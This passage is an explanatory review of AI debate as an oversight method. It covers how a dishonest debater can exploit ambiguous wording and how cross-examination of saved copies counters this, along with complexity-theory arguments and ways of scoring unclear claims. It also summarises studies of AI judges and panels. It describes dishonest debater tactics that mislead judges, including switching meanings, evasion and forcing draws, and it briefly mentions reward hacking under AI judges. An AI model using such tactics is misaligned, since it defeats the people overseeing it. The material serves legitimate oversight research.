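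The iceberg example is harder because the judge has to follow some physics. An iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest side argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "Displacement" is roughly the amount of water an object pushes aside, and a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. The air weighs almost nothing, so losing it hardly changes how much water the iceberg pushes aside.

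If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, because more of the ice is now below the waterline. But the trapped air used to take up some of that space, so the tub doesn't overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would raise the water, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest side can talk about the ice alone when the honest side challenges the increase, and about the ice and air together when the honest side challenges the overflow.

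### Why asking for clarification isn't enough

When a phrase has only two readings, the honest side can ask which one the other side means. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" has many more. It might or might not include the air bubble. It might mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the water displaced by the weight of the ice. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the force the iceberg exerts downwards, which is slightly smaller because air buoys it up. The displaced substance could be air instead of water. These four choices, with two options each, would give up to $2^4 = 16$ readings, though not every combination makes sense.

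Each clarification uses up characters and may introduce another word that needs clarifying. If defining a concept precisely takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will always remain, and the dishonest side can keep choosing between them.

The honest side could instead try to explain the trick, saying that the opponent first used "displacement" for the total, to argue that the water would overflow, and is now defending only a claim about the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge has to keep track of two meanings and where each was used in the argument, with only a few sentences of explanation. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

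A judge can't simply rule against whoever makes an ambiguous claim, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will make ambiguous claims too. Bob's questions about Alice's "average congestion score" showed how easy it is to find another unclear word. If ambiguity alone lost debates, debaters would do better by looking for unclear words than for false claims.

Barnes first considered making debaters write down everything they might want to claim before the debate began. This would have fixed their meanings, but there are far too many possible arguments to write out, especially when an opponent is looking for one the debater forgot. Barnes credits the solution to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater who lacks the later knowledge.

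### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination works like this:

1. When a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was right after writing.
2. Later, the opponent chooses an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It knows what happened before the claim, but not which part of the argument is now in dispute.
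4. The opponent may put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show.
5. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument. The judge doesn't have to read questions that nobody quotes.

Ordinary clarification fails because the debater answering already knows which meaning would help it. Barnes told Filan that, under these rules, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. A copy of the debater from that point could still lie about what it meant, but it wouldn't know which lie would be useful.

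A dishonest debater might respond by choosing a meaning at random each time. If each copy gives one answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the chance that ten copies produce both answers is

$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}.$$

For an even split, this probability is about 99.8%, so the honest side can almost certainly quote a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest, so a debater caught contradicting itself should lose. If the copies nearly always give the same answer, the dishonest side has in effect committed to it.

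The honest side could ask a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three possible outcomes:

- **The copies usually answer "only the ice".** The honest side quotes one of these answers and attacks the link to the conclusion. The tub overflows only if the total displacement goes up, and the claim is only about the ice.
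- **The copies usually answer "ice and air".** The honest side attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, because it has escaped.
- **The copies won't answer, or reject both options.** The honest side rephrases the question to meet any fair complaint. If the copies still won't answer, it quotes them to show that the opponent is being evasive.

In the first two cases, the judge has to assess one step under one reading. The honest side also chooses its attack after learning which reading its opponent is committed to, which reverses the dishonest side's earlier advantage.

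### From PSPACE to NEXP

There is also a mathematical argument for cross-examination. Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

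Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to fairly short computations can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, if both sides play perfectly. Debate in its original form can't go beyond PSPACE, because the judge reads the whole transcript, which must therefore be short. A computer could try every possible debate, reusing the same memory each time, and work out who would win.

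NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, which can mean $2^n$ steps or more for an input of length $n$. The proof can also be exponentially long. When $n$ is 100, $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, so nobody could read such a proof. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP, and theorists believe that NEXP contains harder problems too.

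Barnes and colleagues link the limit of ordinary debate to ambiguity. Suppose a computer runs for $2^n$ steps, its memory holds more than the judge can read, and the dishonest side lies about what the memory contains at the end. If the memory were small, the honest side could ask for its contents at the halfway point, work out which half of the run must contain an error, and repeat the process on that half. Bob used this method to find a single number in the debate about primes up to a billion.

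When the memory is large, the dishonest side can describe the halfway contents only briefly, and many different contents will fit the description. In the first round, the honest side can still identify a wrong half. The contents that follow from the start of the run must differ in at least one bit from those that would lead to the false ending, so the honest side asks about that bit and challenges whichever half the answer contradicts. After another round, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be described only briefly. The dishonest side can then change what it claims each description meant, and no manageable number of ordinary questions will show which half is wrong.

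Cross-examination makes the halving work again. The honest side can ask a copy of the dishonest side, taken from the start of the debate, for any bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which stretch the debaters have reached, so its answers work like an enormous document that the honest side can consult anywhere and the dishonest side can no longer change. If the copy has a definite value for every bit, its false ending means the document contains an incorrect step. The honest side leads the debate to that step, and the judge looks at the few bits it involves. If the dishonest side now gives different values for them, the honest side quotes the copy. A judge can check the enormous proof of a NEXP problem in the same way.

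*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formally defines cross-examination as letting both debaters and the judge question independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. It uses cross-examination to save work on easier problems. As in the debate about a logic circuit, the judge checks only the one step that a debater says is wrong. For a computation of $T$ steps, the judge's work grows with $\log T$, and the number of questions for the human oracle stays constant. Theorists have also used cross-examination in debates that can tolerate some wrong verdicts.

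### What the argument assumes

The copies must not be able to communicate, or to learn how the debate went after they were saved. This is easy to arrange with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests running several copies, or removing the earlier messages from the text the model sees. The question could also reveal what is in dispute, but the opponent writes it and has a strong incentive not to reveal this.

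A second assumption is that the honest side can predict how the other side's copies will answer. It can just ask about one ambiguous phrase, but a long argument may contain thousands of phrases, and the honest side has to know where a question would expose a flaw. Barnes and colleagues assume it knows this because the two debaters are copies of the same model, but that may not be enough, since two copies could spend their effort on different things. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the values a neural network computes as it works, so that each has access to what the other is thinking.

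The proofs also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that they had hoped for too much, because if the debaters can only do computations of polynomial length, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These conclusions have a proof short enough for a judge to check directly, possibly using some random choices. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* similarly argues that debate reaches a smaller class if we count only what a human could verify and don't assume perfect play.

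The step from PSPACE to NEXP is therefore better evidence about ambiguity than about what real debates can achieve. It shows that holding debaters to one meaning removes an obstacle completely, at least for ideal debaters. Real debaters could still lose to an obfuscated argument, one so long that neither side can find its flaw.

### Evasive debaters and inconsistent honest ones

Barnes and colleagues expected that if a dishonest strategy could beat cross-examination, it would probably mix evasion with inconsistency. A copy of the debater might answer every question by saying that the claim is "framed in the wrong way". They argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. An argument needs some specific claims, so a debater who evades every question can't make one.

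This is a good reply when the question is fair, but an honest debater should refuse to answer some questions, such as whether the present king of France is bald. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem, so they stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked them which of two answers to a question was better. "France has no king" could then beat both "yes" and "no". The judge still has to tell a fair refusal from an evasive one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which debaters could also inspect the internal workings of earlier copies of each other, which might help if the tools for doing so became reliable enough.

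Honest copies can also contradict each other. A reader of the 2020 write-up suggested that in human teams, a debater should lose if a teammate answers the same yes-or-no question differently. The same reader pointed out that an opponent could abuse this rule by asking something obscure and irrelevant, like whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and hoping that two honest people would disagree. Another reader noticed that a team could avoid contradicting itself by always answering "yes". Randomly reversing some questions would mostly prevent that.

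Under the original rules, a contradiction doesn't automatically lose the debate, because the judge decides whether it matters. This should be enough for the falling tree example, but less obvious differences are more of a problem, and repeated questioning makes them easier to find. If an honest debater's copies give the same answer 90% of the time, the formula above gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies will answer differently. The opponent can then show the judge that answer next to a normal one. Rhodes found that models sometimes change their answers after harmless rewording, so 90% may be optimistic for unclear cases. It would be fairer to show the judge all ten answers, so that the judge can distinguish a single slip from an even split.

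Vague words are harder to handle. Take the argument that one extra hair never stops a bald man being bald, so a man with a million hairs is bald. The honest side can ask copies of the opponent whether a man with 500,000 hairs is bald, then 250,000, and so on. If the answers change from "bald" to "not bald", about 20 questions will find two neighbouring numbers on which the copies disagree, and the opponent has contradicted its own rule. If the answers never change, the opponent is committed to calling an obviously hairy man bald. But anyone who uses "bald" would probably fail the same test, including an honest debater who only wanted to say that Prince William is bald. Cross-examination can hold a debater to one of several distinct meanings, but not to a sharp boundary the debater never had in mind.

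### Unstable training and forced draws

Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater's copies have to agree with each other, but the opponent, who is also a copy, must not be able to predict what they will agree on. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, with all four players being copies. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they have no secret way to choose it, so the other team can work out any method they use to coordinate and beat it. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A system in training might therefore keep switching tactics without settling on any.

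An honest debater doesn't have this problem, because its argument works on one meaning, which it can announce at once. The instability matters most early in training, when both debaters may still be dishonest. The judge's instructions don't help much at that stage, because they assume that one side never misleads. If the judge reliably favors a debater only when it is completely honest, a debater that becomes slightly less dishonest may get no better results and so have nothing to learn from.

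A dishonest debater could also try to force a draw by creating confusion or prolonging the debate, and cross-examination may give it new ways to do so. Barnes told Filan that draws are as worrying as dishonest wins, because debates that usually end in a draw are useless. A related trick is to keep returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by deducting a little of a debater's score each time it chose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover the lost points by winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding a flaw. A similar deduction might discourage pointless cross-examination.

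### Playing the game with people

The experimenters couldn't save a copy of a person, so they needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. If an answer surprised the opponent, both debaters returned to the round in which the claim first appeared, settled its meaning and continued from there. This depends on good faith, since a debater who was about to lose could keep demanding to go back.

The other substitute used teams of two. The debater's teammate waits outside, then reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question as the debater. In the version from the first write-up, the questioner's own teammate then sees both answers and tries to guess which came from the teammate who waited outside. A correct guess wins the debate. This is meant to catch a debater who adjusts meanings to suit the moment, since their answer should differ noticeably from that of a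 teammate who doesn't know what has happened since the claim.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it, and readers soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team whose chances of winning had fallen below 50% should demand a guess even if it suspected nothing. In *Debate update*, the teammate simply answers the question. This encourages debaters to write clear notes about what they mean, which is close to the rule's purpose.

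In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to look for holes in the rules, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the problem of ambiguity by changing the rules, but not the problem of obfuscated arguments. The team had watched many debates, so its opinion deserves some weight. But the write-up says only that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, and gives no accuracy figures for debates with and without it.

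### What later experiments did about ambiguity

Later experimenters mostly avoided the problem in other ways. Michael and colleagues went back to free text, without recursion or saved copies. Their debaters had up to 750 characters per turn, including quotations from the story, and the judge could ask for clarification after every round. Debaters answered these questions knowing how the debate was going, so they could still exploit two readings of a word. But the judge based the verdict on the whole transcript, where both uses would be visible. Judging the whole transcript is reasonable when a debate runs to about a thousand words, but it means giving up the hope that judges could settle a huge argument by looking at one small piece of it.

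Problems with meaning caused few of the wrong verdicts in these debates. The reported percentages fit 24 mistakes in the debates between people. Two of the 24 depended on slight differences in meaning, and in four the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. But the questions were less clear than the annotators' unanimous answers had suggested. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was, and 10% of their ratings were "totally ambiguous/arguable".

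Cross-examination can't clear up the original question, because no debater wrote it. Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who explained what the question meant without seeing the debate or the answer. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was unclear, debaters argued about what its author meant. They note that a real user's question would depend on that user's situation and goals, and debaters might have to ask about these before choosing an answer. They also warn that a debater could use such a conversation to talk the user into framing the question in a harmful way.

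Recent experiments have restricted what AI debaters can say. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made each debater keep to one line of reasoning to stop it exploiting ambiguity. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) goes further and fixes the content of each turn in advance, so the model chooses only how to phrase it. Each reply also responds to a fixed version of the opponent's claim rather than the opponent's actual words. This makes it easier to measure the effect of style, but debaters who can't choose their claims have little chance to shift between meanings.

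None of these experiments let debaters question earlier copies of each other, although the idea is still current. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a statement is true or false. The wording of the statement would matter a great deal, because an opponent who says "true" to "The iceberg's displacement increases" hasn't committed to either reading of it. To get a commitment to one reading, the debater would have to ask about "the displacement of the ice and the air together".

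The closest thing to a test comes from a different kind of protocol. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let a weak checker return a powerful AI system to a saved earlier state and continue from there. They built the system and ran a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits. Their work shows that developers can use saved states in practice, but the checker is verifying a computation, where a question about a particular bit has only one meaning.

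A direct test would give AI debaters ambiguous claims in ordinary language and compare how often the dishonest side wins when it answers questions itself with how often it wins when a saved copy answers for it. The team at OpenAI worked with human debaters and could only approximate a saved copy, for example by replaying part of the debate. With language models, an experimenter can get a saved copy just by deleting part of the conversation.

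## Choosing a verdict when no single answer exists

Some leaf claims will still lack a single answer after the debaters have rewritten them and questioned each other's saved copies. Suppose Alice says that a city finished a bridge in 2020, and Bob disagrees. Traffic started crossing it that year, but workers were still fitting lights and railings in 2021. People call a bridge finished either when it opens to traffic or when the work ends, and Alice's saved copies answer that she had neither meaning in mind.

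The judge can respond in at least five ways:

| Kind of verdict | On the bridge | Behaviour it rewards | How a debater can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | "True" | Guessing which reading the judge prefers | Leaving a word loose when the judge's usual reading helps |
| Third verdict | "Depends on the reading" | Pointing out a real ambiguity | Creating an ambiguity to escape a loss |
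| One verdict per reading | "True if it means open to traffic, false if it means all work done" | Spelling out the readings | Adding readings until the judge runs out of time |
| Probability | "50% likely to be true" | Moving the judge's number | Confusing the judge so that the number drifts towards 50% |
| Better of two answers | "Bob's answer is better" | Answering more carefully than the opponent | Sounding more careful than the opponent |

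Li and colleagues use a human oracle that returns a single yes or no, so only the forced answer fits it. A proof about debates with that oracle wouldn't automatically cover the other four options.

### Forced answers and response sets

The best evidence about forced answers comes from research on how developers choose AI judges. Usually, people and several AI models rate the same examples, and the developers pick the model that agrees with the people most often. The people and models must each give exactly one rating per example. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking for a response set, which contains all the ratings a person considers reasonable. For the bridge, somebody's response set might be "true", "false", or both.

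Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara judge the same ten claims:

| | Claims 1–4 | Claims 5–7 | Claims 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's response set | True | False | True or false |
| Ana's forced answer | True | False | True |
| Ben's response set | True | False | True or false |
| Ben's forced answer | True | False | False |
| Cara's response set | True | False | True |
| Cara's forced answer | True | False | True |

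Ana and Ben have identical response sets, but they give different forced answers on the last three claims because Ana gives an unclear claim the benefit of the doubt and Ben doesn't. Cara's forced answers match Ana's on all ten claims, although Cara missed a second reading of three of them.

If a developer uses Ana as the standard, Cara looks like the better judge on forced answers, with ten matches to Ben's seven. Ben looks better when the developer compares response sets. This matters if the developer wants to set aside every claim that could reasonably be false, because Ana and Ben would each set aside six claims and Cara only three.

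Guerdan and colleagues describe the link between the two kinds of answer with a simple model. For one claim, let $\theta_T$ be the share of raters who accept only "true", $\theta_F$ the share who accept only "false", and $\theta_{TF}$ the share who accept both. If raters who accept both pick "true" with probability $p$ when they have to choose, then

$$P(\text{"true"}) = \theta_T + p\,\theta_{TF}, \qquad P(\text{"false"}) = \theta_F + (1-p)\,\theta_{TF}.$$

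Suppose 40% of raters accept only "true", 30% accept only "false", and the other 30% accept both and choose by tossing a coin. Then 55% of the forced answers will be "true". But the result would be the same if 55% of raters accepted only "true", 45% accepted only "false", and nobody saw a second reading. Collecting more forced answers wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover response sets from forced answers only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has a separate answer for every possible response set. "True" and "false" are only two answers for three response sets (true, false, or both). Adding "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, fully specifies the task.

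Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and recording how many people accept each answer. This reveals the difference between the two situations above, which forced answers concealed. In the first, 70% accept "true" and 60% accept "false", while in the second, 55% accept "true" and 45% accept "false".

They tested this on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic, with nine commercial AI models as candidate judges. They then measured how well the chosen judges filtered out bad text and estimated how common it was. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice methods did as much as 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

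That figure is the worst case, and the human response sets behind it were simulated. The existing datasets contained only people's forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this rate for AI models by asking for both kinds of answer. On the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 10% to 53% across models. They gave the simulated people rates from the range they found among models. When the assumed rate was below 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of answers instead of only the most common one, did nearly as well as response sets. Forced answers can therefore mislead developers badly, but the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

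Checking would take fairly little work. In the simulations, having both forced answers and response sets for only 100 examples was almost as good as having response sets for all of them. A debate developer could ask judges for both on 100 leaf claims. The judges would have to think harder about each claim, but the debate could still use the forced answer to pick a winner.

Guerdan and colleagues also argue that whoever uses the ratings should decide how to handle unclear cases. A website might remove a comment if it is toxic on any reasonable reading, while a researcher might count only the clear cases. Similarly, a developer might accept "This code is safe to run" only if it is true on every reasonable reading. The developer couldn't apply that rule if the judge answered only "true".

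### When an AI judge picks a reading silently

Developers will probably use AI judges for most training debates, because people can't judge millions of them. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it ambiguity collapse when an AI model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion that people would normally have. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones.

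One example is an American insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked an AI model, which answered yes and gave a tidy explanation. With other prompts, models answered no. A court would ordinarily compare several definitions and publish its reasons, so that lawyers could appeal or later judges could distinguish the case. The model's answer left out the competing definitions that the parties were arguing about.

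Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify several other losses. A reader no longer learns that the case was borderline. The model may also present a value judgment as fact, as when it names the "most qualified" job applicant without saying what it counts as a qualification. Because many people use the same few models, one model's choice can become the standard meaning before anyone has argued for it.

They accept that people and institutions also settle meanings, and that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often the harms occur. Some of the worries seem small for a leaf claim about a bridge. Nobody loses much if an AI judge always takes "finished" to mean "open to traffic", as long as the debaters know this. The worries are more serious for a claim that a policy is "fair" or a risk is "acceptable", because the judge's choice of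 meaning may decide the original question.

Training could make an unstated choice of meaning harder to notice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI judge supplied the rewards. A model trained alone learned to get high rewards without solving its tasks correctly, and training with debate reduced the problem. The experimenters could see this because the tasks were math problems with known answers. If debaters learned to exploit a judge's preferred meaning of "finished", no answer key would reveal it.

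Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest having models show several readings side by side, with a short reason for each. They also describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. An AI judge could run the same check with paraphrases of a leaf claim. The check would miss the ambiguity in the bridge example if every paraphrase kept the word "finished". It would also sometimes flag a clear claim, because models can be inconsistent for no good reason.

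The method used by He and colleagues is to reword rules until AI interpreters agree about them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that such agreement can hide a real choice between defensible moral views. This is a reason to keep a record of the readings a debate's judge rejected, even when several AI judges reject the same ones.

### Giving a probability

A judge can avoid choosing a meaning by saying that the claim about the bridge is 50% likely to be true. But the judge would also give the hidden coin flip 50%, so anyone who sees only the number can't tell whether more evidence would help.

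Probabilities also cause trouble with rewards. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever turns out closer, exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state their real probabilities. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The exaggerator's average lead is then

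$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx -0.09.$$

The exaggerator gains a little when the claim is true and loses a lot when it is false, so it does worse on average.

The calculation only works if the claim turns out true or false, and the claim about the bridge never will. If we use the judge's forced answer as the outcome, the scoring rule will reward accurate predictions of how this judge uses the word "finished".

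### Choosing the better of two answers

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues ask the judge to decide which debater gave the most true and useful information, so the judge doesn't have to reach a verdict of true or false. Barnes and Christiano later applied a similar comparison to the smaller questions within a debate.

This works well for the bridge. If Alice answers "2020" and Bob answers "It opened in 2020, but work continued until 2021", the judge can prefer Bob's answer without deciding what "finished" means. That gives Bob a reason to explain the ambiguity and Alice a reason to explain it first. This kind of verdict rewards a debater for clarifying the claim more directly than any other kind does.

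The comparison helps less when an argument depends on the disputed word. If the city promised to finish the bridge by the end of 2020, somebody still has to decide whether it kept the promise. The better of two answers can also be false, so a judge who prefers Alice's answer hasn't shown that the larger argument can rely on it.

There is also a problem when both debaters give equally careful answers. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, warns that an AI model will favour one of two options even when they have equal merit. If it favours the answer it reads first, experimenters can show it the answers in both orders. If it favours longer answers or answers with more qualifications, debaters will learn to write such answers. An inattentive judge may reward any answer that begins "It depends", whereas Bob's answer was better because it contained a relevant fact.

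### What a panel can repair

One remedy for a judge's quirks is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this as part of a study with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

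| How people reached a verdict | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Chance does not easily explain the three improvements after a debate. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is less certain. The percentages fit 72 groups, which would mean that weighted voting got 47 right and plain voting 45. The votes also came from regrouping judgments that people had made in other parts of the study. Discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

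These results concern mistaken beliefs about the facts. The statements had answers that Carro and colleagues considered correct, though no outside experts had checked them. The rules also required each debater to follow one line of reasoning that matched a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft had existed or that they hadn't. Without this rule, a debater with a false statement might have interpreted it loosely until it meant the same as the true one, because developers train these models to be truthful. The rule made the experiment cleaner, but it removed the kind of dispute that a panel would face over the bridge.

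Voting works differently when a dispute has no single answer. If each judge on a panel of 101 has an independent 60% chance of answering "true", the majority will answer "true" about 98% of the time. If the claim is true and the other 40% of answers are mistakes, the panel is about 98% accurate, because the mistakes rarely outnumber the correct answers.

Now suppose that 60% of people use "finished" to mean "open to traffic" and 40% use it to mean that all the work is done. The calculation is the same, but the 98% is now the chance that the panel adopts the more common usage. The minority aren't mistaken. A larger panel makes the verdict more predictable, which mainly helps a debater who knows which usage is more common. Following the majority is acceptable if the debate is about what most people mean, but the city's promise might depend on how engineers use the word.

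Weighting by confidence could favour the judges who overlooked something. Suppose three of five judges notice both readings and lean towards "true" with a confidence of 55 out of 100. The other two notice only the stricter reading and answer "false" with a confidence of 90. "True" wins the plain vote by three to two, but "false" wins the weighted vote by 180 to 165. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study, where people were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. There is little reason to expect the same when the wording is the problem, because people who haven't thought of a second reading can be very sure of the first.

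Discussion may have a similar effect. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, giving some an accurate general belief and others a false one. In three-judge panels made from a single model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%.

AI judges on a panel sometimes gave up correct answers when the majority disagreed with them. In seven-judge panels made from a single model, minority judges with an accurate belief gave up their answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those with a false belief. In panels of different models with varied personas, the pattern reversed, with accurate judges giving up their answers 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. A judge who is alone in noticing a second reading is also in the minority,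 so a panel that has to agree could easily talk that judge out of it. It seems safer to collect every judge's response set before any discussion.

A panel is more useful for finding ambiguity than for voting on it, but a small one will often miss it. If one careful reader in five takes the less common reading, three judges will all answer alike 52% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52.$$

With seven judges, this falls to 21%. Response sets should help, because a judge can report a second reading without voting for it. The judges could also review each other's reasons anonymously, as the VariErr annotators did, before anyone decides that a lone reading is unreasonable.

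### Whether a third verdict encourages ambiguity

If the judge or panel finds that the bridge was finished on one reasonable reading and unfinished on another, "depends on the reading" is the accurate verdict. Adding an answer like this also makes a rating task fully specified. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a similar practice in courts, where judges can decide a case narrowly, or decline to decide it, to avoid settling a contested question too early.

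A debater who is about to lose will like this verdict for a different reason. Let a win be worth 1, a loss 0, and "depends" $d$ to each side. Suppose a debater would win with probability $p$ if the claim were clear. By adding some loose wording, it can get a verdict of "depends" with probability $a$, without affecting its chances otherwise. Its average score changes by

$$\big[(1-a)p + ad\big] - p = a(d-p).$$

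Loose wording therefore raises a debater's average score whenever $d$ is greater than $p$. If "depends" counts as a draw, so that $d = 0.5$, every debater who expects to lose gains from loose wording. If a debater with a 10% chance of winning can produce a draw half the time, its average score rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The honest opponent's score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, although the facts are the same.

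Giving both sides zero doesn't solve this if the debaters are training to beat each other, because only the difference between their scores matters then, and two zeros have the same effect as a draw. Making the debater who wrote the unclear claim lose doesn't work either, because opponents would then search for unclear words.

Giving a separate verdict on each reading is more informative, but the judge still has no winner if the claim is true on Alice's reading and false on Bob's. It also takes more time, because a few ambiguous words can combine into a dozen or more readings. Letting each side propose only one reading would limit the work but could leave out the reading that matters.

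Several rules might make the third verdict harder to abuse:

| Rule | How it might help | What could go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who alleges ambiguity must write out two readings with different verdicts | Stops vague complaints and harmless ambiguities | The second reading may be far-fetched | Untested in debates |
| A saved copy of the author chooses between the readings | Stops the author from choosing whichever meaning now helps | The author may have had neither reading in mind | Barnes and colleagues tried versions with people but published no accuracy figures |
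| "Depends" counts against an author who refuses to choose | Makes evasion costly | A question may offer two bad choices | Untested |
| Alleging ambiguity costs a small fee | Discourages hopeless allegations | The fee may deter honest ones | Untested; Barnes and Christiano charged for choosing the next topic |
| Several judges must independently accept both readings | Stops one confused judge from declaring a draw | A small panel may miss a real ambiguity | Untested in debates |

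The fee is harder to set than it looks. If an allegation succeeds with probability $s$, it is worth making when $s(d-p)$ exceeds the fee. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and a 20% chance of persuading the judge that a clear claim is ambiguous. With $d = 0.5$, the allegation is worth $0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.08$ to it. An honest debater who has found a real ambiguity might have a 30% chance of winning and a 90% chance of persuading the judge, so its allegation is worth $0.9 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.18$. A fee of 0.1 would deter the dishonest debater but not the honest one.

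But if the dishonest debater is persuasive enough to succeed half the time, its allegation is worth 0.20, and any fee high enough to deter it would also deter the honest debater. The fee therefore helps only if judges are already fairly good at recognising a real ambiguity, and a well-trained debater will have stopped using crude tricks first.

The most promising arrangement is probably to make "depends" a last resort. A debater who alleges ambiguity would first have to write out two readings that lead to different verdicts, and the judge would reject any reading that nobody would seriously hold. A saved copy of the author would then choose between the remaining readings, and the judge would rule on the one it chose. The judge could answer "depends" only if copies of the author gave no consistent answer to a fair question.

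Experimenters could test this by including some leaf claims they already know are clear. If trained debaters obtain "depends" on many of these, the rules are failing. They should also include borderline claims, such as whether a man of average height is tall, to check that judges don't avoid "depends" altogether. Someone who honestly makes such a claim may have no exact height in mind, and a rule that penalises every unclear answer would teach them to invent one.

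## Limiting what unsettled claims do to the whole argument

When a judge rules on whether the city finished its bridge in 2020, the ruling can also decide everything above that claim in the tree. If the claim is unsettled, meaning that its reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, the meaning of one word may decide the whole debate. Theorists have studied the related problem of how to stop a judge's mistake on one claim from affecting the claims above it. Much of their work also applies to unsettled claims, but some does not, because they usually assume that each answer is either right or wrong.

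### What the human oracle leaves out

Irving's human oracle, $H$, gives each possible answer to a question with some probability. For the bridge, that might be 60% "true" and 40% "false". Each query to the judge returns one answer drawn with these probabilities, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* assumes that the draws are independent.

A 60/40 split can arise in different ways. Everyone might read the claim the same way but find the evidence hard to judge, so that each person has a 60% chance of saying "true". Or 61% of people might take "finished" to mean open to traffic, while the rest take it to mean that all the work is done, and each person gives the answer that fits their reading 95% of the time.

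| | Hard evidence | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are "true" | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 52% | About 90% |

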